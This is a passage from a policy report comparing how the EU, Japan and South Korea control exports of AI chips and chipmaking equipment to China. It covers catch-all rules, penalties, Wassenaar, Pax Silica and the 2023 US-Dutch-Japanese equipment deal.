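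None of the 20 entries in the 2025 package names high-bandwidth memory, but one covers machines that etch deep vertical holes through silicon. Memory makers fill these holes with metal to connect the chips in a stack. The package therefore restricts a tool for making this memory but not the finished stacks.

METI also tightened some existing entries. One had covered certain etching machines only if the plate holding the wafer had at least 20 zones with separate temperature control. METI lowered the minimum to 10, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid the control by fitting a plate with slightly fewer than 20 zones.

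Japan's February 2026 revision also added controls on modules with reprogrammable chips, using the EU's threshold of 1.8 million lookup-table inputs. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025) describes this as implementing agreements reached in the international forums, although the EU classifies the same item as going beyond the Wassenaar list. Japan promulgated the revision on 14 November 2025, the same day the EU published its own update.

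### Unlisted goods and named buyers in Japan

Japan reformed its catch-all controls separately, with effect from 9 October 2025. Exporters already needed a licence for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. For unlisted goods that might be used in conventional weapons, exporters to most countries had to apply only if METI told them to. They must now apply without being told if they judge the risk of such use to be high. The new duty covers selected goods, and Baker McKenzie's *輸出管理規制及び対ロシア制裁等のアップデート* (2025) gives machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples.

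This rule applies more clearly to China than the EU's military catch-all does, because it does not depend on an arms embargo. Suppose a dealer in Osaka learns that Nvidia H20 chips, which fall below the TPP threshold, are going to a Chinese maker of military drones. If the chips are among the selected goods, the dealer must apply for a licence. The rule covers only military uses, so an unlisted vacuum pump for a Chinese factory that makes commercial AI chips needs no licence in Japan or the EU.

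The reform also addresses the rerouting of goods through friendly countries. Japan had exempted exports to 27 trusted countries, known as Group A, from the catch-all. METI can now order an exporter to apply for a licence even for a Group A destination. According to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025), the main aim is to prevent circumvention. Group A includes the United States, South Korea (which Japan removed in 2019 and later restored) and 18 EU members, among them Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan, Singapore and the other nine EU members, such as Estonia and Romania, are not in Group A.

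METI also keeps an End User List of foreign organisations that it suspects of involvement in developing weapons of mass destruction or missiles. It announced 42 additions on 31 January 2025, which took effect on 5 February. Exporters can still supply a listed organisation, but they must apply for a licence unless the goods clearly will not be used for such weapons.

Japan's End User List had grown to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions by 9 October 2025, according to Hamamoto, and METI had begun to include some because of concerns about conventional weapons. Japanese officials had told Allen and Goldston that they planned a list of military end users. The End User List is still narrower than the American Entity List, because BIS can list a company for any activity it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Allen and Goldston found that, as of March 2025, no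 US ally had publicly imposed American-style end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies.

### How METI decides, and what penalties apply

A Japanese exporter first checks whether its product is on the list. If it is, the exporter applies to METI with documents about the buyer and the intended use. METI's licensing division reviews the application, sometimes after consulting other ministries, and looks for links between the buyer and armed forces or military research.

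METI has more room to approve sales to China than American officials usually have. Reuters reported in July 2023, as Allen and Goldston note, that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial under its new equipment controls. A Chinese factory might therefore receive a listed Japanese machine even where an American toolmaker would expect to be refused a license. The text of the law does not show how often METI approves such sales.

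Companies with regular customers can obtain bulk licences instead of applying for every shipment. In May 2025 METI moved some goods from its general bulk licences to a stricter kind, which covers repeated sales to the same customer. It also relaxed the conditions for obtaining the stricter licence for photoresists, masks and mask-writing machines. Some established suppliers therefore had less paperwork, even though the control list had grown.

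Exporting without a licence can bring up to seven years in prison, a fine, or both, according to Hamamoto. The maximum fine is ¥20 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, so for servers worth ¥500 million it would be ¥2.5 billion. For items connected with nuclear and similar weapons, the maximum prison term is ten years. METI can also ban a company from exporting for up to three years, which could hurt a large manufacturer more than a fine. Many violations are probably mistakes, since Hamamoto's company cites METI data in which wrong classification accounted for 52% of violations in the 2024 fiscal year.

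### South Korea's lists and licensing bodies

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which include dual-use goods and arms. The government lists these items in annexes to a public notice. The trade ministry licenses dual-use items, including chips and AI servers. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration licenses military goods, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission licenses nuclear items.

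The Korea Trade Security Administration, still known by its old acronym KOSTI, advises exporters on whether their goods are on the list but does not make licensing decisions. In August 2024 the government gave it a new Korean name to reflect its wider duties, including technology security, policymaking support and industry analysis.

KOSTI also studies other countries' controls, and in February 2025 it announced reports on the new Dutch and Japanese measures. The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported that the measures would have a limited effect on South Korea and might even create opportunities. If those opportunities involve South Korean companies selling what Dutch and Japanese companies no longer can, this is the backfilling that American officials worry about.

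South Korea's catch-all control covers unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, as Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) explains. Since an amendment to the Foreign Trade Act took effect in June 2020, the catch-all provision has also named conventional weapons. South Korea also has a denial list of people, companies and institutions, but it reflects UN Security Council sanctions and does not include a broader group of Chinese technology companies.

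South Korea has gone further against Russia. It designates unlisted goods with possible military uses, and exporters need case-by-case approval to send them to countries such as Russia and Belarus, according to The Asia Business Daily in December 2024. South Korea can therefore restrict unlisted goods by destination. Doing the same with chipmaking equipment for China would be a much harder political decision, because China is a far more important market for Korean companies.

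Under South Korea's Foreign Trade Act as it stood in 2024, exporting a strategic item without a licence carried up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. The maximums were seven years and five times the value if the exporter intended to spread such items internationally. Enforcement has since become stricter. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, describes illegal exports as shifting from a "trade violation" to a "national security crime".

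### South Korea's entry for AI chips

Before August 2024, Article 19 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the trade ministry to control items only in line with the international export-control forums. An amendment that month added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". The ministry can now also adopt controls that a smaller group of countries has agreed on, so a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement no longer prevents it from acting.

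The Korean law firm BKL describes a revision of South Korea's public notice that renumbers a group of Korean entries, 3A901 to 3A903, as 3A501 to 3A504 and widens their scope. The old entry 3A903 already covered chips for AI. Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025 that South Korea had not yet joined Japan and the Netherlands in controlling advanced chip technology outside the international lists, but that account is now incomplete.

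South Korea's revised AI-chip entry is numbered 3A501.a.16, as in the EU, and depends only on TPP. BKL describes some of the changes as made and others as still to come, so the older entry may remain in force for now. BKL's summary does not make the threshold clear. Since the EU and Japan both use 6,000, and South Korea has copied the EU's numbering, the most likely figure is 6,000, which an H200 would comfortably exceed.

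The new entry matters less to Korean manufacturers than a control on memory would. In December 2024, the United States extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment from South Korea because it judged that the country had no equivalent controls. The new entry does not fill this gap because it is based on processing performance, and ordinary memory stacks only store data. Allen and Goldston thought the United States might exempt South Korea if South Korea adopted matching controls.

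Korean law does not clearly cover remote use of AI chips either. Kim (2026) writes in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that the rules deal with acts such as providing, transmitting and teaching technology, and do not treat access to computing power as a separate category. Japan's Articles 25 and 48, which cover technology and goods, seem to leave the same gap. In both countries, as in the EU, the American rule of November 2026 may therefore require a licence for a chip rental that local law allows.

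### National core technology

South Korea has a separate law for industrial secrets, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. In March 2025 it covered 76 "national core technologies". Companies that work with these technologies must meet strict security requirements at their sites and get the trade ministry's approval before exporting them. The ministry also reviews foreign investments in these companies, including mergers and joint ventures.

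South Korea strengthened its industrial technology protection law from 22 July 2025. The minister can now tell a company to apply for a ruling on whether its technology is on the list, for example in some cases where the technology came from state-funded research. This will make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by not asking whether they apply. Shin & Kim's *개정 산업기술보호법 시행령의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2025) adds that the minister can appoint "technology security centres" to help with these rulings and with export approvals.

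The law's main purpose is to protect South Korea's competitive position. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, which Allen and Goldston cite, reports that the South Korean government has often used the law to stop transfers to China that would harm Korean companies, even when the transfers have no direct link to weapons. Industrial espionage is a large part of the problem. In September 2024, police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of trying to steal secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker.

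The law also restricts know-how rather than products. If a process for making memory is a national core technology, SK Hynix needs approval to transfer it to a Chinese firm, but this law does not stop the company from selling the memory. This makes sense for Korean industry, which keeps its export income and denies a competitor the means to catch up. It does much less for the American aim of limiting China's AI computing power, because Chinese AI chip designers need the finished memory.

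### The three jurisdictions' legal powers

The control lists and Japan's catch-all controls have changed the most since Allen and Goldston's March 2025 comparison. Each date below is when a measure took effect or when a source described it.

| Kind of control | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based | Common list covers AI chips at a TPP of 6,000 (15 November 2025). Member states can add their own items (three national lists published in July 2026). | METI list covers 23 types of equipment (23 July 2023) and AI chips at a TPP of 6,000 (28 May 2025; data-rate condition dropped 14 February 2026). | Law allows controls agreed outside the main forums (August 2024). An AI-chip entry exists, with a revision to rely on TPP alone (after March 2025; 6,000 is likely). |
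| End-user | No list in export-control law (2021 Regulation). Sanctions name some companies. | End User List has 835 organisations, with weapons-related concerns (9 October 2025). | Denial list reflects UN sanctions (March 2025). |
| End-use (catch-all) | Weapons of mass destruction, and military use in countries under an arms embargo (2021 Regulation). Sixteen states extend it to exporters with suspicions (May 2026). | Weapons of mass destruction, and conventional weapons for selected goods to most countries (9 October 2025). | Weapons of mass destruction and delivery systems (September 2026), and conventional weapons (named in the Act since June 2020). Designated goods for Russia and Belarus also need approval (December 2024). |
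| Services | Technical assistance linked to the catch-all uses (2021 Regulation). | Services linked to weapons of mass destruction (March 2025). | Services linked to weapons of mass destruction (March 2025). A separate law restricts transfers of national core technology (strengthened 22 July 2025). |

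## Through what channels do the three coordinate?

The EU, Japan and South Korea can come to share a new export control in several ways. Governments can agree on it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, or a smaller group can adopt it in parallel. The United States can also apply its own rule to a country's exports and offer to lift it once that country has a matching control. Governments also discuss technology security in political forums such as the G7 and the US-led Pax Silica, but these forums do not oblige members to adopt export controls.

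### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states. They include Japan, South Korea, the United States, Russia and every EU member except Cyprus, but not China or Taiwan. The states maintain a common list of dual-use items, and each controls those items under its own law.

A change to the list can take almost two years from proposal to law. One state drafts the change, such as a new entry for processors above a certain speed, and sends it to the others. Technical specialists meet in Vienna to negotiate the wording. They consider whether buyers could get the item from countries outside the Arrangement, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether the item can be described clearly and objectively. The annual plenary, usually in December, decides by consensus, so one objection blocks a proposal. If nobody objects,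 each government writes the entry into its national law. The EU brought the few changes agreed in 2024 into force in November 2025, almost a year after the plenary.

Even when the Wassenaar Arrangement's participating states adopt a proposal to control an item, each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. States notify one another of certain refusals, but Germany can still approve a sale similar to one Japan has refused. A Wassenaar entry for AI chips would have committed all participating states to requiring licences for them, but would not have obliged any state to turn down a Chinese buyer.

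Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. Its members restricted sales to communist countries, and each needed the others' consent to export the most sensitive items. They dissolved CoCom in 1994. Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under its founding document, the Arrangement will not be directed "against any state or group of states" or impede genuine civilian trade.

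That clause rules out some of the American controls. A licence requirement for items going to chip factories in China, or to companies with headquarters there, singles out one country, so it could not become a Wassenaar control. A performance threshold applies to every buyer, so the states could in principle use one to list AI chips without mentioning China. The main obstacle to such a listing is Russia's vote. Western governments have cut off Russia's own supply of chips since 2022, so it has little reason to help them extend their controls. Even if Russia were removed, India or Turkey could still veto the listing.

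### Parallel national lists

Officials call the usual way of bypassing Russia's veto "Wassenaar minus one". A group of like-minded states agrees on a specification, and each adopts it nationally as if the plenary had approved it. Wassenaar's rules allow this because participating states have always been free to control more than the common list. But the practice has no treaty or secretariat, and outsiders track it mainly by comparing national laws.

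Controls on quantum computers and the newest transistor designs spread in this way. Several EU states adopted national controls in 2023 and 2024, Japan and the United States added theirs in September 2024, and the EU added the controls to its common list 14 months later.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls by including a licence exception in its September 2024 rule. The exception let American exporters send the newly controlled items to countries with such controls without applying each time. South Korea did not qualify at first. Until August 2024, its law had not allowed controls agreed outside the main forums.

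Japan and the EU added their AI-chip entries next, and South Korea then revised its own. This route is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but the lists do not change at the same time. The EU's entry took effect three months before Japan dropped its condition on data rates. During those months, exporting an Nvidia H800 from Germany required a licence, but the chip was not on Japan's list.

Parallel adoption also depends on each government having the legal power to act. For its 2025 update, the EU relied on the agreement of all 27 member states. This in effect replaced a forum where Russia has a veto, but it also meant that any single member state, such as Hungary or Cyprus, could block the update. Japan's government needed only to amend its own orders, which helps explain why it moved first.

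### Exemptions from American rules

The United States can also apply pressure through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. BIS widens the rule to cover a type of foreign-made product, then exempts exports from countries whose own controls it considers equivalent. A government without an exemption can adopt a matching control and ask for one, or leave its companies to apply for US export licences.

BIS used this method in December 2024, when it exempted chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korean equipment or high-bandwidth memory, for which Seoul had no equivalent controls.

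If SK Hynix wants to sell memory stacks to a Chinese company that designs AI chips, it has to apply to BIS for a licence, even though the stacks are made in South Korea and never enter the United States. If Seoul adopted a matching control and BIS exempted exports from South Korea, SK Hynix would still need a licence, but it would apply to the South Korean trade ministry instead.

The South Korean government would benefit from having its own officials judge the sale, as they know the industry better than BIS does. But it would also have to refuse some sales to China in its own name, whereas it can now attribute the restriction to Washington. The United States would gain a second enforcer, with officers at Korean ports.

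South Korea's revised AI-chip entry leaves out memory, so it does not complete the exchange. BIS also decides alone which foreign controls are equivalent, and it can withdraw an exemption. In its November 2026 rule, BIS applies similar pressure over enforcement by threatening countries that tolerate evasion.

### Who belongs to the political forums

Membership of the political forums is uneven, and the countries that matter most for a particular part of the supply chain are often missing.

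| Forum | EU and member states | Japan | South Korea | Commitment on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Germany, France and Italy are members; the EU takes part | Yes | No | Political statements in favour of cooperation |
| US–Japan–South Korea talks | No | Yes | Yes | Political promises to cooperate |
| Pax Silica Declaration | The EU and at least six member states | Yes | Yes | Recognises the importance of cooperation on enforcing existing national policies |
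| San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes | Yes | Common definitions and proposed working groups |

### How the EU joined Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists Japan and South Korea among the seven original signatories of the Pax Silica declaration. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories.

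Greece, Finland and Sweden signed Pax Silica before the EU did, which increased the pressure on Brussels to join as a bloc, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour. France was among the most vocal critics and portrayed the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. The French and several other governments also asked whether membership could weaken the EU's control over its own export rules.

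The Commission answered with a written statement to the Council, which Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* describes. The Commission promised to keep the Council informed, seek its guidance and preserve EU unity. It also stated that participation would not affect export controls under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law. Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the plan without discussion on 3 June 2026.

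The EU then joined Pax Silica. A Commission spokesman told reporters that a senior Commission official travelled to the United States to sign the declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published on 25 June, confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU.

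Germany and the Netherlands joined in the same week. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents membership as a way to keep the country's leading role in the chip sector. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, suggested that Italy would follow soon, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Italy had signed by 28 August, when a memo from the Office of the Government of Lithuania, *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis kritinių mineralų ir retųjų žemės elementų* (2026), listed it as a signatory.

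At least six EU member states belong to Pax Silica: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Lithuanian memo proposed that Lithuania join too. Estonia became an observer in June and signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published the day the Commission announced its signature, does not list France as a member.

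### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention export controls, licences or China, although Euronews described Pax Silica as an initiative to coordinate export controls and joint investment. In the closest passage, the signatories acknowledge the value of working together when they enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies. Because these are policies each government already has, Japan can sign without adopting a Dutch control, and South Korea can sign without restricting memory chips.

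The declaration isn't legally binding, as the Commission told the member states. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Signing did not settle old disputes either. American and Dutch officials were still arguing over ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China the week the Netherlands joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*.

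Pax Silica is better understood as a programme for investment and supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* separates American policy into measures that protect technology, such as the 2022 chip controls, and measures that promote trusted supply chains abroad. It finds that Pax Silica emphasises building an economic order among partners more than denying technology to China. Helberg made a similar point at the June summit, saying that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

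Access to American chips was part of the appeal for the EU. According to Agence Europe, the Commission joined on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed the EU's supply of advanced semiconductors, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this. The statement does not guarantee supply. In it, the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States said it would "endeavor" to facilitate chip exports once they were in place. The EU's access to finished AI chips therefore depends partly on how closely it aligns with US security policy, as South Korea's exemption does.

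PaxPass, the most practical project so far, will combine cargo verification, AI-based risk assessment and faster customs clearance for trusted shipments, and the United States has committed $50 million to it, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The State Department plans to start in Panama. The system would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, but national authorities would still decide whether to release a shipment, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The outlet had not confirmed a contractor or a start of operations by 17 November. If the system works, it could affect the movement of AI chips more directly than the declaration does.

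Taiwan's government has the most direct authority over the TSMC factories that make most of the leading AI chips, but it is not a member of Wassenaar or Pax Silica. It takes part in Pax Silica without having signed.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Japan, South Korea, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed it.

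The new declaration deals with security more directly than the first. Its signatories agree to protect two classes of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release. One is sensitive technologies, including goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capabilities, whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and the digital systems that manage cargo.

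These definitions are broad enough to include AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, but they lack the technical limits a control list needs for exporters to check their products against it. A Korean company, for example, could not tell from the declaration whether a particular memory stack requires a licence. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies to protect these assets, which again leaves the content of those policies to each government.

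The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that support innovation
- the adoption of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for advanced AI, in important sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation across the technologies that advanced AI needs
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of advanced AI

No group has export controls as its named subject. The last group seems the most likely to discuss them, although the groups on supply chains and security hubs could discuss how chips move through ports. The State Department said the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Bureaucracy Times points out that the text leaves implementation open. The declaration also creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*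 (2026).

Joining the coalition gives a country little protection from American export controls. Singapore signed on 15 November, and the next day BIS filed the rule that added it to the countries for which AI chips need an American licence.

The EU's absence is harder to explain. The ten governments signed at a "Founders Retreat", which suggests that the State Department invited early members, though India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed without being among the seven original signatories. The EU's internal procedure may be part of the reason. The Commission had promised to consult the Council about any change in the substance of Pax Silica, and a text about protecting technology would have reopened the French questions about export controls. That would not explain why the Netherlands and Germany, which had joined in their own right, also stayed out.

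If the working groups begin with the ten signatories, Japanese and South Korean officials will discuss common definitions of sensitive technology with the Americans before EU officials do. This would matter little if the groups only exchanged views, but more if they drafted specifications for parallel controls, because the EU would then have to adopt or reject a text it had not helped to write.

### China's objection

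Neither declaration names China, but both clearly relate to it. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that the signatories in San Francisco had China in mind, and described the text as a message to Beijing. The State Department released the text four days before the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen.

Ten days after the signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of a large market. The declaration contains no trade bans, so the charge of a blockade does not fit it, though it fits the American chip controls better. The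 commercial argument is stronger, since Korean memory makers and ASML also worry about losing Chinese customers.

The EU had received a similar warning in June from Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University. He said that Pax Silica could expose Europe to American rules that reach beyond US territory and force it to buy more American technology. Tao (2026) reported his remarks in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Such rules exist, but they do not depend on membership. The Foreign Direct Product Rule applied to chips in Europe before the EU signed and would still apply if it left.

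### The G7 and the trilateral talks

The G7 is the older forum for economic security. At Hiroshima in May 2023, its leaders affirmed the importance of cooperating on export controls for technologies such as microelectronics, but left each government to decide what to control. The G7's membership also fits the chip industry poorly, because neither the Netherlands, the home of ASML, nor South Korea, the main source of high-bandwidth memory, belongs. Some EU governments still wanted to protect the G7's role. Before the EU joined Pax Silica, the Commission got American assurances that the initiative would not duplicate or replace the G7's work on digital policy, economic security and raw materials.

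The United States, Japan and South Korea have a separate process. Their leaders met at Camp David in August 2023 and promised to cooperate more closely on export controls and to give early warnings about supply-chain disruptions. Their commerce and industry ministers held a first joint meeting in June 2024, and the three governments set up a secretariat that November. They have also created a network for officials who enforce technology controls.

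These talks connect Tokyo and Seoul more regularly than any forum that includes Brussels. Their effect on the rules is less clear. The talks had produced no Korean control on memory when BIS imposed a US control less than a year and a half after Camp David.

### How much happens without the United States?

The EU, Japan and South Korea have no export-control forum of their own, and their direct contacts mostly concern other matters. The EU concluded digital partnerships with both countries in 2022 and signed a memorandum on semiconductors with Japan in July 2023. The work on chips under these agreements covers research and early warning of shortages, and does not commit either side to license the same exports. The Commission described its ties with both countries as "close bilateral cooperation in the area of digital and tech" when it made the case for Pax Silica.

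Japan and South Korea hold a bilateral dialogue on export controls, but it has dealt largely with a dispute between them. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that Korean chip and display makers needed, including photoresists. It then removed South Korea from its group of trusted destinations. Officials from the two trade ministries resumed talks in 2023. Japan lifted the restrictions on the chemicals that March and had restored South Korea's status by July. This direct settlement eased trade between the two countries but did not produce a common policy towards China.

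The control lists are the best evidence of coordination beyond Washington's own rules. The EU and Japan chose the same threshold for AI chips, higher than the American one, and are unlikely to have done so independently. But the arithmetic error in both texts suggests that they were based on an American original, and US officials may well have taken part in the discussions.

The three can therefore agree on technical specifications that differ from American ones, but their larger decisions still tend to follow American action. The Netherlands and Japan controlled chipmaking equipment after negotiating with Washington, and South Korea's main incentive to control memory is an American exemption. Without the United States, the three would probably continue to exchange technical drafts and warnings about shortages, but they have not yet adopted a major chip control together on their own initiative.

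## What happened when Japan and the Netherlands aligned with the United States?

The 2023 agreement on chipmaking equipment is the best-documented case of allies matching an American chip control. Japan and the Netherlands both began requiring licences for some of their most advanced machines within eleven months of the first American rules. Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime, and the Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones.

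### How the three governments reached a deal

The United States acted first and alone in October 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could, so waiting for allies would have let them buy more. The Biden administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

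The risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies would take over the business American companies had lost. The American rules singled out 11 types of machine that no foreign company could replace at the time. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace them on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese firms had suggested the American rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

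The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023, but published no text. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not settled all the details. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it restricted exports of advanced lithography machines to China and included a promise not to backfill lost American sales. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, called it a significant accomplishment in *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf* (2023). He thought it was the first time since the Cold War that allies, without an invasion prompting them, had jointly controlled specific exports to a specific country outside the established forums.

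The Dutch trade minister announced the new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March, and Japan published its plans later that month. Neither government named China as the target or mentioned a deal with the United States, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The Dutch letter listed three aims: preventing undesirable uses such as military deployment, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. China's ambassador to the Netherlands still warned that "China won't just swallow this", and Chinese officials raised the arrangement at the World Trade Organization.

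Japan began enforcing its controls on 23 July and the Netherlands on 1 September. Dutch companies could still deliver machines under licences they already held until 1 January 2024, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. For those machines, the Dutch controls took effect almost 15 months after the American ones.

### What China bought during the delay

The usual measure of the delay's effect is a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. CSIS concluded in a March 2025 study of allied export controls that the delay allowed Chinese firms to stockpile on a massive scale.

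Other import figures are more mixed. The South China Morning Post reported on Dutch lithography machines and Li (2023) on equipment from Japan, both using data from the Chinese consultancy JW Insights. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* gives totals for longer periods. In the table, "about" marks amounts calculated from the reported changes.

| Chinese imports | Period | 2022 | 2023 | Change | Source |
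|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment, all countries | June and July | $2.9bn | $5.0bn | Up about 70% | Financial Times, in CSIS |
| Chipmaking equipment, all countries | January to July | $21.6bn | $18.0bn | Down 17% | Mobile World Live |
| Lithography machines from the Netherlands | January to July | About $1.57bn | $2.58bn | Up 65% | South China Morning Post |
| Lithography machines from the Netherlands | July | About $0.08bn | $0.63bn | Nearly eight times as much | South China Morning Post |
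| Equipment from Japan | January to June | About $5.56bn | $4.83bn | Down 13% | Li |
| Equipment from Japan | June | About $0.90bn | $0.80bn | Down 10.5% | Li |

The first two rows probably count different goods, because $21.6 billion over seven months averages about $6.2 billion every two months, more than twice the Financial Times figure for June and July 2022.

The evidence of a rush is strongest for Dutch lithography machines. The increase in July alone, about $550 million, was roughly a quarter of the rise the Financial Times found over two months. By the end of July, China had imported more Dutch lithography equipment than the €2.2 billion (about $2.36 billion) that ASML had forecast in January as its Chinese sales for the whole year.

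The Japanese figures are weaker evidence. Imports from Japan rose 41.6% between May and June 2023, which fits a rush to beat the July deadline, but they were still lower than in June 2022.

Customs totals also don't show which models arrived or whether the new rules would have covered them. Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, a summary of the Financial Times report, says Chinese buyers were mainly expanding production with technology that the controls did not cover. Some machines that arrived in July may have been ordered long before the deal. But the Financial Times data leave out components, spare parts and materials. An industry source told CSIS that South Korean firms were "gorging themselves" on sales of spare parts and subsystems, so the data may understate how far foreign suppliers were replacing American ones.

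Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose 44%, to $25.9 billion, in the first seven months of 2024, after the controls had taken effect. They should have fallen if factories had only brought forward their purchases. Mobile World Live attributes the rise to stockpiling ahead of wider American sanctions, but factories making older kinds of chips could also still buy most of what they needed. The extra $2.1 billion of imports in June and July 2023 is therefore good evidence that buyers hurried, but a poor estimate of how many restricted machines they received because of the delay. A better estimate would need delivery dates for each model.

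### The gaps in the 2023 deal

In his February 2023 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Wolf described a deal that appeared to cover only listed items, not uses or users. He expected Japanese and Dutch companies to remain free to sell goods and services to China that their American competitors could not.

The controls left a gap because Dutch and Japanese citizens, unlike American citizens, did not need a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Industry sources told CSIS that foreign experts, none of them American, continued to advise SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, after October 2022. South Korean firms also trained Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories.

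The Netherlands and Japan have since narrowed this gap through their dealings with companies. The Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts, according to CSIS. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) says both governments have taken significant and often discreet steps to stop toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories. But a restriction on ASML does not bind an engineer who leaves the company to advise a Chinese factory.

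The second gap, the lack of end-user lists naming Chinese chip companies, was still open in March 2025. It matters most for companies such as YMTC, China's leading maker of storage memory. The United States put YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022, which reportedly hit the company hard. But by autumn 2023 YMTC had regained enough confidence to resume advanced production, according to press reports cited by CSIS. The reports attributed this to government subsidies, better Chinese tools, American machines it already owned, and Dutch and Japanese equipment. Backfilling therefore seems to have contributed to YMTC's recovery, though the reports don't show how much.

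Wolf's third gap concerned China's own equipment makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that the October 2022 rule restricted both chipmaking equipment and the goods used to develop and produce it in China. The deal with Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent restriction on those goods. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers studied their American competitors' supply chains and approached the non-American suppliers directly. A Japanese company could, for example, sell the same unlisted valve to Applied Materials in California and to AMEC, a maker of etching machines in Shanghai.

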